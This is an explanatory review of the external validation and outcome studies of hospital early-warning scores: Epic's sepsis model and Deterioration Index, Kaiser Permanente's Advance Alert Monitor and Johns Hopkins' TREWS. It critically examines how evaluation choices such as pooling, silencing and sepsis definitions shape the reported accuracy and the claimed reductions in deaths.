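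*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, by Dutta and colleagues, reports less consistent results from Mass General Brigham. Excluding scores calculated after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those calculated after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, so the patients left in that comparison were probably sicker and harder to tell apart.

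Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so in both tests a patient whose sepsis nobody ever suspects counts as not having it, and an alert about that patient counts as false. Live alerts can also prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model went live, but the old model had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

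### Different thresholds and missing scores

At Emory, 60% of patients with sepsis reached a score of 37 before onset, but Michigan had to lower the threshold to 14 to identify the same share. Part of the reason is that 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's. Patients who arrive with an infection often stand out from others in the waiting room, whereas those who develop sepsis in hospital are already ill with something else. Earlier research also found that sepsis was harder to predict when it began in hospital.

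Differences in patients cannot fully explain the different thresholds, since OHSU had nearly as much hospital-onset sepsis as Michigan but a threshold of 29. Local training probably contributes, because it gives each hospital a slightly different model, and a score of 30 may not mean the same risk at every hospital. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluation. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems.

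Some patients with sepsis had no usable score. Epic found in its own testing that scores varied widely during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was back, and it advises hospitals to disregard those scores. The evaluators therefore had no usable score for patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of patients with sepsis at Emory, 15% at OHSU, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how fast they draw blood and run the test.

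Wong and colleagues excluded these patients. Counting them as missed cases would lower the sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. An alert might have added little for many of them, because doctors who order cultures and antibiotics so early already suspect an infection. Still, a hospital can't expect the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases.

### Judging every score at Tufts

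Tuttle and colleagues tested the global version at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, in and around Boston. Their study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, covers 31,951 hospitalisations between August and October 2024, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The model ran in silent mode, and the team used Epic's suggested threshold of 25.

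The first analysis used the usual method of one score per hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At the threshold, sensitivity was 62% and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues consider this method biased, because it selects scores using knowledge that nobody on the ward has. If a patient sets off a useless alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, Monday's alert is not counted. The patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which gave most of them little time to reach a high score. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, had already warned against choosing the moment of prediction by counting back from the event. In their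 intensive care data, models trained without this method did better in realistic tests, with an AUROC of 0.88 instead of 0.83 for predicting death in hospital.

The bias can also go the other way. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have more hours of scores than patients with sepsis had before onset, so they had more chances of a high score by accident. Matching the two groups on time raised the AUROC for the highest score by 0.08.

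The Tufts team then evaluated the model every hour, starting two hours after each patient's admission. Each time, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC was now 0.62. The PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

Dutta and colleagues also ran the second model silently at Mass General Brigham and allowed eight hours for sepsis to begin. Their version, trained on local data, reached an AUROC of 0.84 per prediction over 198,494 encounters.

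### Explaining the gap between 0.62 and 0.84

Local training may explain the difference. Tuttle and colleagues expect that the model would have done better at Tufts if they had adapted it, and Epic told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that localisation is designed to address differences between sites. Epic cited the four-system validation in support, but that study found large differences between sites that had all localised the model, with prediction-level AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the site and the time allowed.

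The encounter-level results also fit poorly with this explanation. Tufts reached 0.86 with the global version, in the middle of the range for locally trained versions. If the lack of local training had seriously weakened the model, that figure should have been lower too. None of these studies compared the global and local versions on the same patients, which would settle the question.

The other candidate is the arithmetic. Dutta and colleagues pooled the scores from all hours of all stays and computed one AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, then averaged them:

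average AUROC = (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here A is the AUROC at a given hour, and n is the number of patients observed at that hour. *Two-step interpretable modeling of Intensive Care Acquired Infections* (2023) uses the same kind of average for infections in intensive care.

An invented example shows how much the two methods can differ. Suppose a useless score depends only on time, giving every patient 30 points during the first 12 hours and 5 points afterwards. The hospital records 1,000 early scores, 40 of them followed by sepsis, and 9,000 late scores, 10 of them followed by sepsis. At any given hour all patients have the same score, so every hourly AUROC is 0.5 and so is the average. But the pooled AUROC is 0.85, because most scores followed by sepsis are 30 and most of the others are 5.

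At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and high scores were also more common early in the stay. In the first two hours, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Pooling the hours raises the model's measured performance because of this pattern, while averaging hourly results does not. The average also weights each hour by the number of patients rather than sepsis cases, so late hours with hardly any sepsis can lower it considerably.

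The alert counts suggest that the arithmetic matters more than local training. At Tufts, one alert in 25 was true (an NNE of 25) at a threshold that caught about 60% of cases. In the four locally trained systems, the NNE was 24 to 69 for sepsis within 4 hours and 21 to 35 within 12 hours. Tufts staff would have had about as many false alerts per true one as staff elsewhere, even though the AUROC at Tufts was much lower. The comparison is rough because the Tufts team counted hourly maximums instead of every score.

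Some evidence suggests that pooling predictions from different hours does not fully explain the gap between the high pooled AUROC and the low hourly average. At Mass General Brigham, the prediction-level AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency visits are mostly short, so pooling should add little to the AUROC there, yet the model did best in that setting. Do and colleagues found that matching patients on time lowered their model's prediction-level AUROC by 0.06 in American intensive care data and hardly changed it in Berlin. A model that separates patients well on arrival and poorly later could also produce the gap.

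The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About 68% of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the encounter-level AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

The hourly figure better reflects what the score adds to what a nurse already knows. The nurse can see that a patient has just arrived and knows that new arrivals are more likely to have sepsis. The score is useful to the extent that it helps the nurse judge which of two new arrivals, or of two patients on their third day, is more likely to have it.

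### What silencing can hide

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour silencing period after each alert. The prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Suppose our surgical patient's score reaches 26 at 6:00, mostly because her pulse is fast after the operation. A nurse responds to the alert and finds nothing worrying. An infection begins at 9:00, and by 11:00 her score is 70, but the software sends no further alerts until 14:00 because it sent one at 6:00. The first alert came too early to help, and the second comes half an hour before she meets the sepsis criteria at 14:30.

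The timing of sepsis makes this more likely. Alerts are most frequent just after arrival, and most sepsis begins within 12 hours of arrival, so an eight-hour pause in alerts after an early false alarm covers much of the period when sepsis usually begins. Tuttle and colleagues believe such false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis.

However, the drop to 0.53 probably exaggerates the harm from silencing alerts. Suppose the 6:00 alert had been right and sepsis had begun at 10:00. The nurse would have had four hours' warning and would not have needed another alert at 7:00. If the evaluator treats the silenced hours as negative predictions, they count as misses. If the evaluator leaves them out, the later hours still include the patients the model missed but not those it caught. Either choice lowers the AUROC, even when silencing has not harmed the patient.

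Handler and colleagues count repeats of a correct alarm as unwanted, which makes silencing look much better. In a worked example with two events, a system without silencing raises eight alarms, of which staff need only two. Four of the other six are false, and two are repeats that ordinary counting would treat as correct. A 40-minute silence reduces the unwanted alarms from six to one.

Silencing reduces the number of alerts. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at their four systems, the total fell substantially, but the PPV stayed low. Do and colleagues studied intensive care, using a threshold that caught 80% of the scores shortly before sepsis. In Berlin, a four-hour silence reduced alarms from 0.55 to 0.14 per hour for each patient without sepsis, and from 0.74 to 0.18 for each patient with it. Both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the remaining alarms were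 no more reliable than before.

A hospital choosing a silencing period would want to know how many patients with sepsis still get an alert early enough for someone to act on it, which an AUROC doesn't measure. One possible compromise is to allow an alert during the silencing period if the score rises sharply, which would have produced an alert for our patient well before 14:00.

### Three definitions of sepsis

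Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3; a computable version of SEP-1, the basis for Medicare's hospital quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis across hospitals. The PPV and warning time below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
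|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV per encounter | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although Epic's design and the local training both used Sepsis-3. One likely reason is that the model's inputs include vital signs, and SEP-1 dates the onset of sepsis from signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse or a fever, together with organ dysfunction. The PPV was still lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many patients met the definition. Under the Adult Sepsis Event, onset came soonest after arrival, which left the model less time to collect data and give a warning.

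These differences make it risky to compare AUROCs between studies. For example, the new model's 0.82 at Michigan was based on the Sepsis-3 definition, while the original model's 0.63 there was based on a different one. The side-by-side comparison by Wong and colleagues is better evidence that the model improved, because it applied the same definition to both versions.

The alerts were imprecise under every definition of sepsis and at every threshold. With the Sepsis-3 definition and a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases at Mass General Brigham but flagged 21% of encounters, so staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Even at very high scores, which few patients reached, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

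### Effects on patients

Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether the second model's alerts helped patients, and both call for studies that do. Accuracy figures are a poor substitute for such studies. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) applied three ways of counting to one set of hospital risk scores and got clearly different results. The data could not show which result, if any, matched what a randomised trial would have found.

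*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, does report outcomes, from a single health system that made the scores visible to clinicians on 21 August 2024. The abstract calls the software Epic's Early Detection of Sepsis Model and gives no version number. Neither the name nor the date identifies the version, because Dutta and colleagues use that name for both, and many hospitals were still using the first version in August 2024, although the second had been available for almost two years.

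The researchers compared 86,884 inpatient encounters from the 14 months before that date with 14,254 from the four months after it. They also trained models on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened later without the alerts. In-hospital mortality in the later period was 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%. Long stays (5.6% against 8.0%) and antibiotic use (43.5% against 47.0%) were also less common than expected. The preprint concludes that the sepsis model is safe and effective.

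That conclusion is too strong for a study of this kind, and the fall in mortality, a third of all inpatient deaths, is suspiciously large. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 46% of patients who died in hospital had sepsis. If the share was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent about 70% of deaths among patients with sepsis, unless they also saved many patients without sepsis. The later period also ended on 26 December, before the second half of winter. Sepsis itself was less common after the alerts began, and fewer patients received antibiotics. A healthier group of patients would explain both changes, whereas it is not obvious why an alert that prompts doctors to treat infections sooner would cause either.

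## The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic also supplies a score that is not limited to sepsis, the Epic Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals use. It is meant to predict whether a patient will soon need a rapid response team, move to intensive care, go into cardiac arrest or die. Every 15 minutes, the software uses 31 measures in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, to compute a score from 0 to 100.

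Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe the index as an ordinal logistic regression, a variant of logistic regression for outcomes that can be ranked, for example by severity. Epic trained it on more than 130,000 encounters, but Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, noted that the company had not released its parameters or training procedure. By late 2024 Epic had not published a peer-reviewed study of how it developed the index, and the index's accuracy figures are in a document that only Epic's customers can open.

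### Accuracy in outside tests

Patel and colleagues pooled the outside tests of Epic's tools published in journals between January 2018 and August 2025. Apart from the sepsis model, four tools had more than one such test.

| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
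| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Of the models in the analysis, the Deterioration Index had the highest pooled AUROC, and its result was the closest to Epic's own figure. Epic told TechTarget that the analysis mostly covers its first-generation models.

The index's AUROC averaged 0.79 but varied widely between sites. It was 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients and 0.85 at one of the seven Yale New Haven hospitals, which together supplied two-thirds of the 542,983 encounters. The lowest AUROC at Yale, 0.72, was at the hospital with the oldest patients and the highest rates of death and transfer to intensive care. The first sepsis model also did worse where patients were sicker.

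The PPV varied even more. At a threshold of 54, 14.5% of high scores at Yale were followed within 24 hours by a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care. A study in San Diego found a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 60, with 30% of cases detected. In a group of 392 COVID-19 patients at Michigan, the PPV was 74% at a threshold of 69. This PPV was probably higher mainly because 26% of those patients deteriorated, compared with about 5% at Yale, although the threshold was also higher.

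In the Yale study, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, the paper-based NEWS beat the index. At the same specificity, NEWS had a positive predictive value of 19% and gave a median warning of eight hours before a patient's first deterioration, compared with one hour for the index. The researchers counted each missed event as zero hours of warning. The index missed 46% of events at that threshold and NEWS missed 33%, so the index's low median mostly reflects missed patients rather than late alerts.

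One of the study's authors is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, the AI score that ranked first. That conflict of interest matters less for the comparison between the index and NEWS, which is free to use. However, the study cites two others, from Michigan and Vanderbilt, in which the index appeared to do better than NEWS. The outcome at Vanderbilt included calls to the rapid response team, and staff may have made some of those calls because they saw a high index score.

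### Stanford: alerts to the patient's own nurse and doctor

Before switching on the alerts, Stanford Hospital tested the index on 6,232 of its own patients to see how well it predicted emergencies 6 to 18 hours ahead. The hospital chose a threshold of 65, at which about 20% of alerts were correct and the index caught about 20% of emergencies, leaving staff to identify the rest without an alert. At Yale, the same threshold would have caught 30% of events.

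When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the physician. The alert prompted them to hold a short structured meeting, go through a checklist of possible reasons for the decline and consider preventive steps, but it did not require any particular action. Stanford introduced the system in four general medical units, one in January 2021, another in May and the last two in October.

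Gallo and colleagues evaluated it by regression discontinuity, comparing patients just above and just below the threshold of 65. They used each patient's highest score during the stay, excluding any scores after a first emergency. Of the 9,938 patients admitted to the four units by November 2022, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. They fitted one line to the outcomes below 65 and another to those above, then measured the gap between the lines at 65. The main outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

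Escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), or about one fewer for every 10 patients with an alert. The interval runs from one fewer for every 5 patients to one fewer for every 125. The estimated death rate was 0.4 points lower, with an interval from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher, so a substantial benefit or a substantial harm is still possible.

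Several checks support the main result. Patients on either side of the threshold were similar in age and other illnesses. The team also ran the same analysis on 1,731 patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to anyone, and found no significant gap at 65. But the result was sensitive to how many patients the researchers included. For every window they tried, from 1 to 15 points on either side of the threshold, the estimate was fewer escalations, but the interval included zero once the window was wider than 9 points.

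Using each patient's highest score is a weakness because the alert can affect that score. Suppose our 70-year-old surgical patient reaches 66, her doctor treats her promptly, and her score starts to fall. Without the alert, it might have climbed to 80, outside the window. Patients who respond well to treatment may therefore cluster just above the threshold while those who respond badly move out of range, which would exaggerate the benefit. Gallo and colleagues expected any such effect to hide a benefit instead, by adding sicker patients to the group just above 65. They found no sign of patients bunching there. The test on silent scores cannot show whether the alert distorted the result, because no one acted on those scores.

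A fall in escalations also may not mean that patients did better, because staff decide when to make rapid response calls and transfer patients to intensive care. A meeting at the bedside may help the patient improve enough that a call is unnecessary, but a nurse may also not call the team because the doctor is already there, which is not a benefit to the patient.

### Patients far from the threshold

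The estimate applies to patients whose score peaks at about 65, but of the 771 patients in the main dataset who reached 65, 421 peaked more than 7 points above it. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert may be redundant for these 421 patients, because staff can already see that they are in trouble. A patient whose score never exceeds 40 has such a low risk that an alert could hardly improve the outcome.

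If both suggestions are right, the alert helps most in the middle range, and Stanford's figure overstates the average benefit for all alerted patients. But the data do not show this. A very sick patient might instead gain more from a prompt visit than a patient who scores 65. The researchers propose moving the threshold and repeating the analysis at each new level. A hospital that lowered it to 55, for example, could learn whether alerts help patients who score 55, though its staff would have to handle many more alerts.

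### RWJBarnabas: alerts to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the same index but sent the alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the committee that made this choice wanted to reduce paperwork and avoid delays. It began testing the index in February 2023 at the group's main hospital in New Brunswick and adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive. A pilot began there in May 2023, three more hospitals joined later that year, and the alerts went live across the group in March 2024.

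The system sorts patients into three colour bands: green up to 30, yellow up to 59 and red from 60. A red score triggers a text message to the rapid response team with the main reason for the alert. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software sends no message if the patient is already getting intensive care or is receiving comfort care only. It also sends none if the patient has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours, since someone should already have responded.

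Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician at the group, and colleagues published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in July 2026. They studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the share of these patients who died fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% after. The share of stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

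The plan here included more team activations, whereas at Stanford a rapid response call counted as a bad outcome, so the two results are hard to compare even though the hospitals used the same score. Pennic takes the steady number of transfers as proof that early visits reverse patients' decline on the ward. But the same number of patients may have moved to intensive care earlier, when treatment was more likely to work.

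### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

The group's figures compare patients before and after the alerts began, so other changes could have contributed. The later patients seem to have been at somewhat lower risk from the start, because the odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. On the adjusted figure, mortality would have fallen to a little under 20% instead of 18.6%. Adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers measured.

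Closer charting could also lower the death rate without preventing any deaths. The study counts only high-risk patients, and the score that defines them depends on what nurses record. Nurses trained on the index may take vital signs more often and catch brief spikes they would previously have missed. More patients would then reach a score of 60, including some who are not very ill. Suppose that 1,000 patients reached 60 before the alerts and 231 of them died. If closer charting added 331 patients with a death rate of 5%, the overall rate would drop to 18.6%, although the original 1,000 fared no better. Charting would have to increase the number of high-risk patients by a third to explain the whole fall, which seems a lot, but a smaller increase could explain part of it.

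Deaths among all inpatients are a better test, because that figure does not depend on which patients reach a score of 60. Six months after the alerts went live across the group, RWJBarnabas told Becker's Hospital Review that inpatient mortality had fallen by 15%, based on data not yet peer reviewed. Charting is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but the group was making other changes, so the fall does not show that the alerts were responsible. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news item from AONL, an association of nurse leaders, credits a 20% fall over two years to the index and a new sepsis alert, and says the group had also started reviewing patient deaths to learn from them. The item cites an article from June 2024, only three months after the alerts went live across the group. If the 20% figure is right, deaths were probably already falling at hospitals that did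 not yet have the alerts.

RWJBarnabas was also still moving its hospitals to Epic's software, a project due to finish in October 2024. The index runs inside that software, so at recently converted hospitals, staff may still have been learning the system when they treated the "before" patients. Care could then have improved as staff got used to it, even without the alerts. A new record system also changes how nurses enter readings, which could affect the scores.

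The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The share of stays with a rapid response team activation rose by 12.2 percentage points, and mortality fell by 4.5 points. If the extra activations had caused the whole fall, more than one in three of them would have saved a life. Using the smaller, risk-adjusted fall, more than one in four would have. Rapid response teams are unlikely to be that effective, though part of the fall may have come from alerts bringing them sooner to patients they would have seen anyway.

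The researchers think the result probably came from a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the teams, rather than from the score alone. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". If so, a hospital that switched on the index without the training and the response teams should not expect the same fall in deaths.

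Stanford's method could help separate these causes at RWJBarnabas, because training, new software and death reviews would not produce a sudden drop in deaths at a score of exactly 60. With 11 hospitals, the group would also have far more patients near the threshold than Stanford did, so it would have a better chance of detecting an effect on deaths.

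## Kaiser Permanente's and Johns Hopkins' warning systems

At RWJBarnabas, the software texts the rapid response team directly. At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, the Advance Alert Monitor sends every alert to specially trained nurses who work remotely and read the patient's chart before anyone on the ward hears of the alert. At Johns Hopkins, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) sends sepsis alerts directly to the clinicians treating the patient and prompts them to judge whether each alert is correct.

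### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Every hour, the Advance Alert Monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or moving unexpectedly to intensive care in the next 12 hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the model as a logistic regression. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, alertness, time in hospital and the patient's wishes about resuscitation. It also uses two summary scores, one for how abnormal the patient's current readings are and one for the illnesses doctors diagnosed in the past 12 months. Kaiser trained the model on 649,418 hospitalisations from 2010 to 2013, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated.

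An alert fires when the estimated risk reaches 8%. This threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 175 ward patients would have about five a day. This keeps the workload light, but the model, which has an AUROC of 0.82, detects only 49% of deteriorations at that threshold.

Suppose our 70-year-old surgical patient's score crosses the threshold at 9:00. A remote nurse sees the score, which is hidden from staff on her ward, and reviews her chart. If the alert seems warranted, the remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. That nurse carries out a structured assessment and speaks to the patient's doctor, who can start a rescue plan (which may include an early move to intensive care), request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then follows the patient and checks that staff complete the agreed steps.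 Rapid response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients of their own, so responding to an alert doesn't take them away from other patients.

In a pilot that began at two hospitals in 2013, Kaiser showed clinicians the scores every six hours on a dashboard in the record. It later hid the scores from hospital staff to limit alert fatigue. Escobar does not report how often the remote nurses decide against a call, so it is unclear how many false alerts they keep from the wards. A later report by Martinez and colleagues covers all 21 hospitals and a model with 99 variables, but the summary of it in *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* does not give that rate either.

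### The rollout at 19 hospitals

Kaiser switched on the system at its other 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so in most months some hospitals had the alerts and the others served as a comparison. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and transfers went first, in random order. The order of the other 16 was based on practical considerations. For hospitals that didn't have the system yet, the researchers used stored data to identify the patients who would have set off an alert.

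Of 548,838 hospitalisations on the wards, 43,949 (8%) reached the threshold, 15,487 of them at hospitals with the system running. In that group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% of those whose alert was not sent to anyone. After adjustment for illness, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), a difference of 3.8 percentage points. If the programme caused the whole difference, it prevented one death for every 26 patients who reached the threshold. Escobar estimates that it prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 ward hospitalisations and 520 a year, although 3.0 per 1,000 of Kaiser's 153,000 such hospitalisations would be about 460.

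Among patients who never reached the threshold, 30-day mortality hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.02). If care had simply been improving everywhere, fewer of them should have died too. There is also little sign that attention to alerted patients harmed patients without alerts, who stayed in hospital only very slightly longer. But they also had 6% fewer admissions to intensive care, so something besides the alerts was probably changing at these hospitals.

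The timing of the rollout is a weakness. The first four hospitals supplied 60% of the patients who had live alerts, while six hospitals joined only in the last three and a half months of the study. Raw mortality among patients over the threshold fell at all 19 hospitals. It fell more at the last six (from about 20% to 11%) than at the first four (from about 23% to 17%), although one would expect the benefit to be larger where staff had used the system for years.

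Incomplete follow-up may account for some of this. The researchers counted patients they could not follow for the full 30 days as survivors. If follow-up stopped when the study did, some deaths are missing among patients who had an alert in the final month, when every hospital had the system. The missing deaths would affect the results for the last six hospitals most. Only about 1,000 of the study's 15,487 hospitalisations are involved, too few to explain more than a small part of the overall difference.

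It is also unclear how the programme would have saved lives. The researchers found no clinically important change in how often staff took vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that does not explain why fewer died. Escobar accepts that a broader change in hospital culture could be responsible. The study is still stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison at RWJBarnabas, because it includes hospitals without alerts over the same period and counts deaths after discharge.

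### The clinician's page at Johns Hopkins

TREWS ran at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C., starting in April 2018. Three linked papers published in July 2022 cover its use, the views of its users and patients' outcomes. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the first paper, reports that the team set each hospital's threshold to catch 80% of the sepsis cases in its past records. Kaiser had accepted a much lower sensitivity to get fewer alerts. The model uses laboratory results, vital signs, notes, procedures and medication, but leaves out antibiotics, which removes one source of the label leakage seen in the first Epic model.

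The alert is an icon in the clinician's patient list. It doesn't block the chart with a pop-up, and nobody has to respond to it. Clicking it opens a page with the measurements the model used and a star beside the most influential ones. To choose which to star, the software replaces each measurement with the average for all patients and recalculates the risk. If our patient's risk falls sharply when an average lactate replaces her own, lactate gets a star. A doctor or advanced practice provider can then confirm that she has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The same page tracks her treatment and lets the doctor order more. A nurse can also look at the alert first and pass it on.

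Over two years TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 31,591 of them, about 13 per hospital per day.

| | All alerts | Alerts for patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 31,591 | 8,033 |
| Evaluated within 1 hour | 53% | 54% |
| Evaluated within 3 hours | 73% | 74% |
| Ever evaluated | 89% | 95% |
| Confirmed, among those evaluated | 38% | 71% |

These response rates are very high for an alert that staff are free to ignore. Nurses at Duke ignored 86% of the alerts from an older system. But the share of alerts confirmed is a poor measure of accuracy. About half of the 10,644 alerts that clinicians confirmed were for patients who did not have sepsis under the definition the researchers later applied to the records. The PPV by that definition was 25%. Some of these patients may have had infections that never became sepsis, or sepsis that the definition missed, and some doctors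 may have agreed too readily with the computer. Henry and colleagues could not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

TREWS flagged 82% of patients with sepsis, which Henry and colleagues contrast with the 33% that the first Epic model flagged at Michigan. The comparison is unfair to Epic because the Michigan team counted only alerts from before sepsis began, whereas the 82% includes patients flagged at any time. TREWS alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears, because clinicians asked for something they could verify. Many of the flagged patients were already being treated. Only 3,775 of the 8,033 flagged patients with sepsis were included in the analysis of treatment times, which was limited to patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it.

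### Who responds to the alert

Whether an alert was evaluated within three hours depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely than ward staff to evaluate an alert in time. Clinicians who had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days were also more likely to do so. The chance was 6% lower when the unit had many alerts that day. The patient's symptoms and severity made no clear difference at this stage.

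Once a clinician had opened an alert, the likelihood of dismissal varied with the patient's condition and the time of day. Henry and colleagues studied 2,463 patients who had sepsis, a prompt evaluation and a substantial course of antibiotics, and found that clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of them (29%). Dismissal was 46% more likely for patients who were severely ill in general, and 28% more likely for those who lacked the usual signs, such as a fever or raised lactate. It was about 20% more likely in the evening and at night. These dismissals seriously limit any design that relies on the doctor's agreement, because an alert can add most for patients with unusual symptoms.

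The starred reasons seem to have had little to do with the high response rate. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. None fully understood the model, and they did not think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They had little time to study which measurements mattered. They trusted TREWS because they had seen it work on their own patients, colleagues recommended it, and the developers answered questions and adjusted the software. All of them preferred it to the hospital's previous pop-up, which one doctor found irritating because it kept recommending another lactate test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

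The interviewees had chosen to take part and worked at one hospital with an unusually attentive development team. Staff at a hospital that simply bought the software might be less patient with it.

### Deaths after a prompt confirmation

In the third paper, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. They compared patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours with everyone else, including patients whose alert a clinician dismissed, answered late or never opened. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

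All of these patients had an alert, so we cannot tell from the comparison how many would have died without TREWS. The patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may also have been less likely to die anyway. If our surgical patient has a fever, a high white cell count and an infected wound, her doctor will probably confirm the alert at once. If she has just had a heart attack, the doctor may attribute her low blood pressure to that and dismiss the alert. The heart attack also makes her more likely to die, whether or not the doctor confirms the alert.

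Patients whose alerts are promptly confirmed can have lower mortality than other patients even if confirmation has no effect on survival. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 patients with sepsis have a straightforward illness and a 12% risk of death, while 300 have a complicated one and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group and 40% for the second. Mortality is then 13.4% among patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed and 16.5% among the rest. That difference of 3.1 points is nearly as large as the one Adams and colleagues found.

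Adjustment removes this bias only to the extent that the record captures what made a case complicated, and doctors at the bedside notice things that it doesn't contain. Crowding could also contribute, since a doctor with too many patients may leave alerts unanswered and give worse care. Other biases make TREWS look less effective. Clinicians were less likely to dismiss alerts for patients over 70, who are at higher risk of death. Some clinicians also treated sepsis without recording an answer on the page, which puts well-treated patients in the unconfirmed group.

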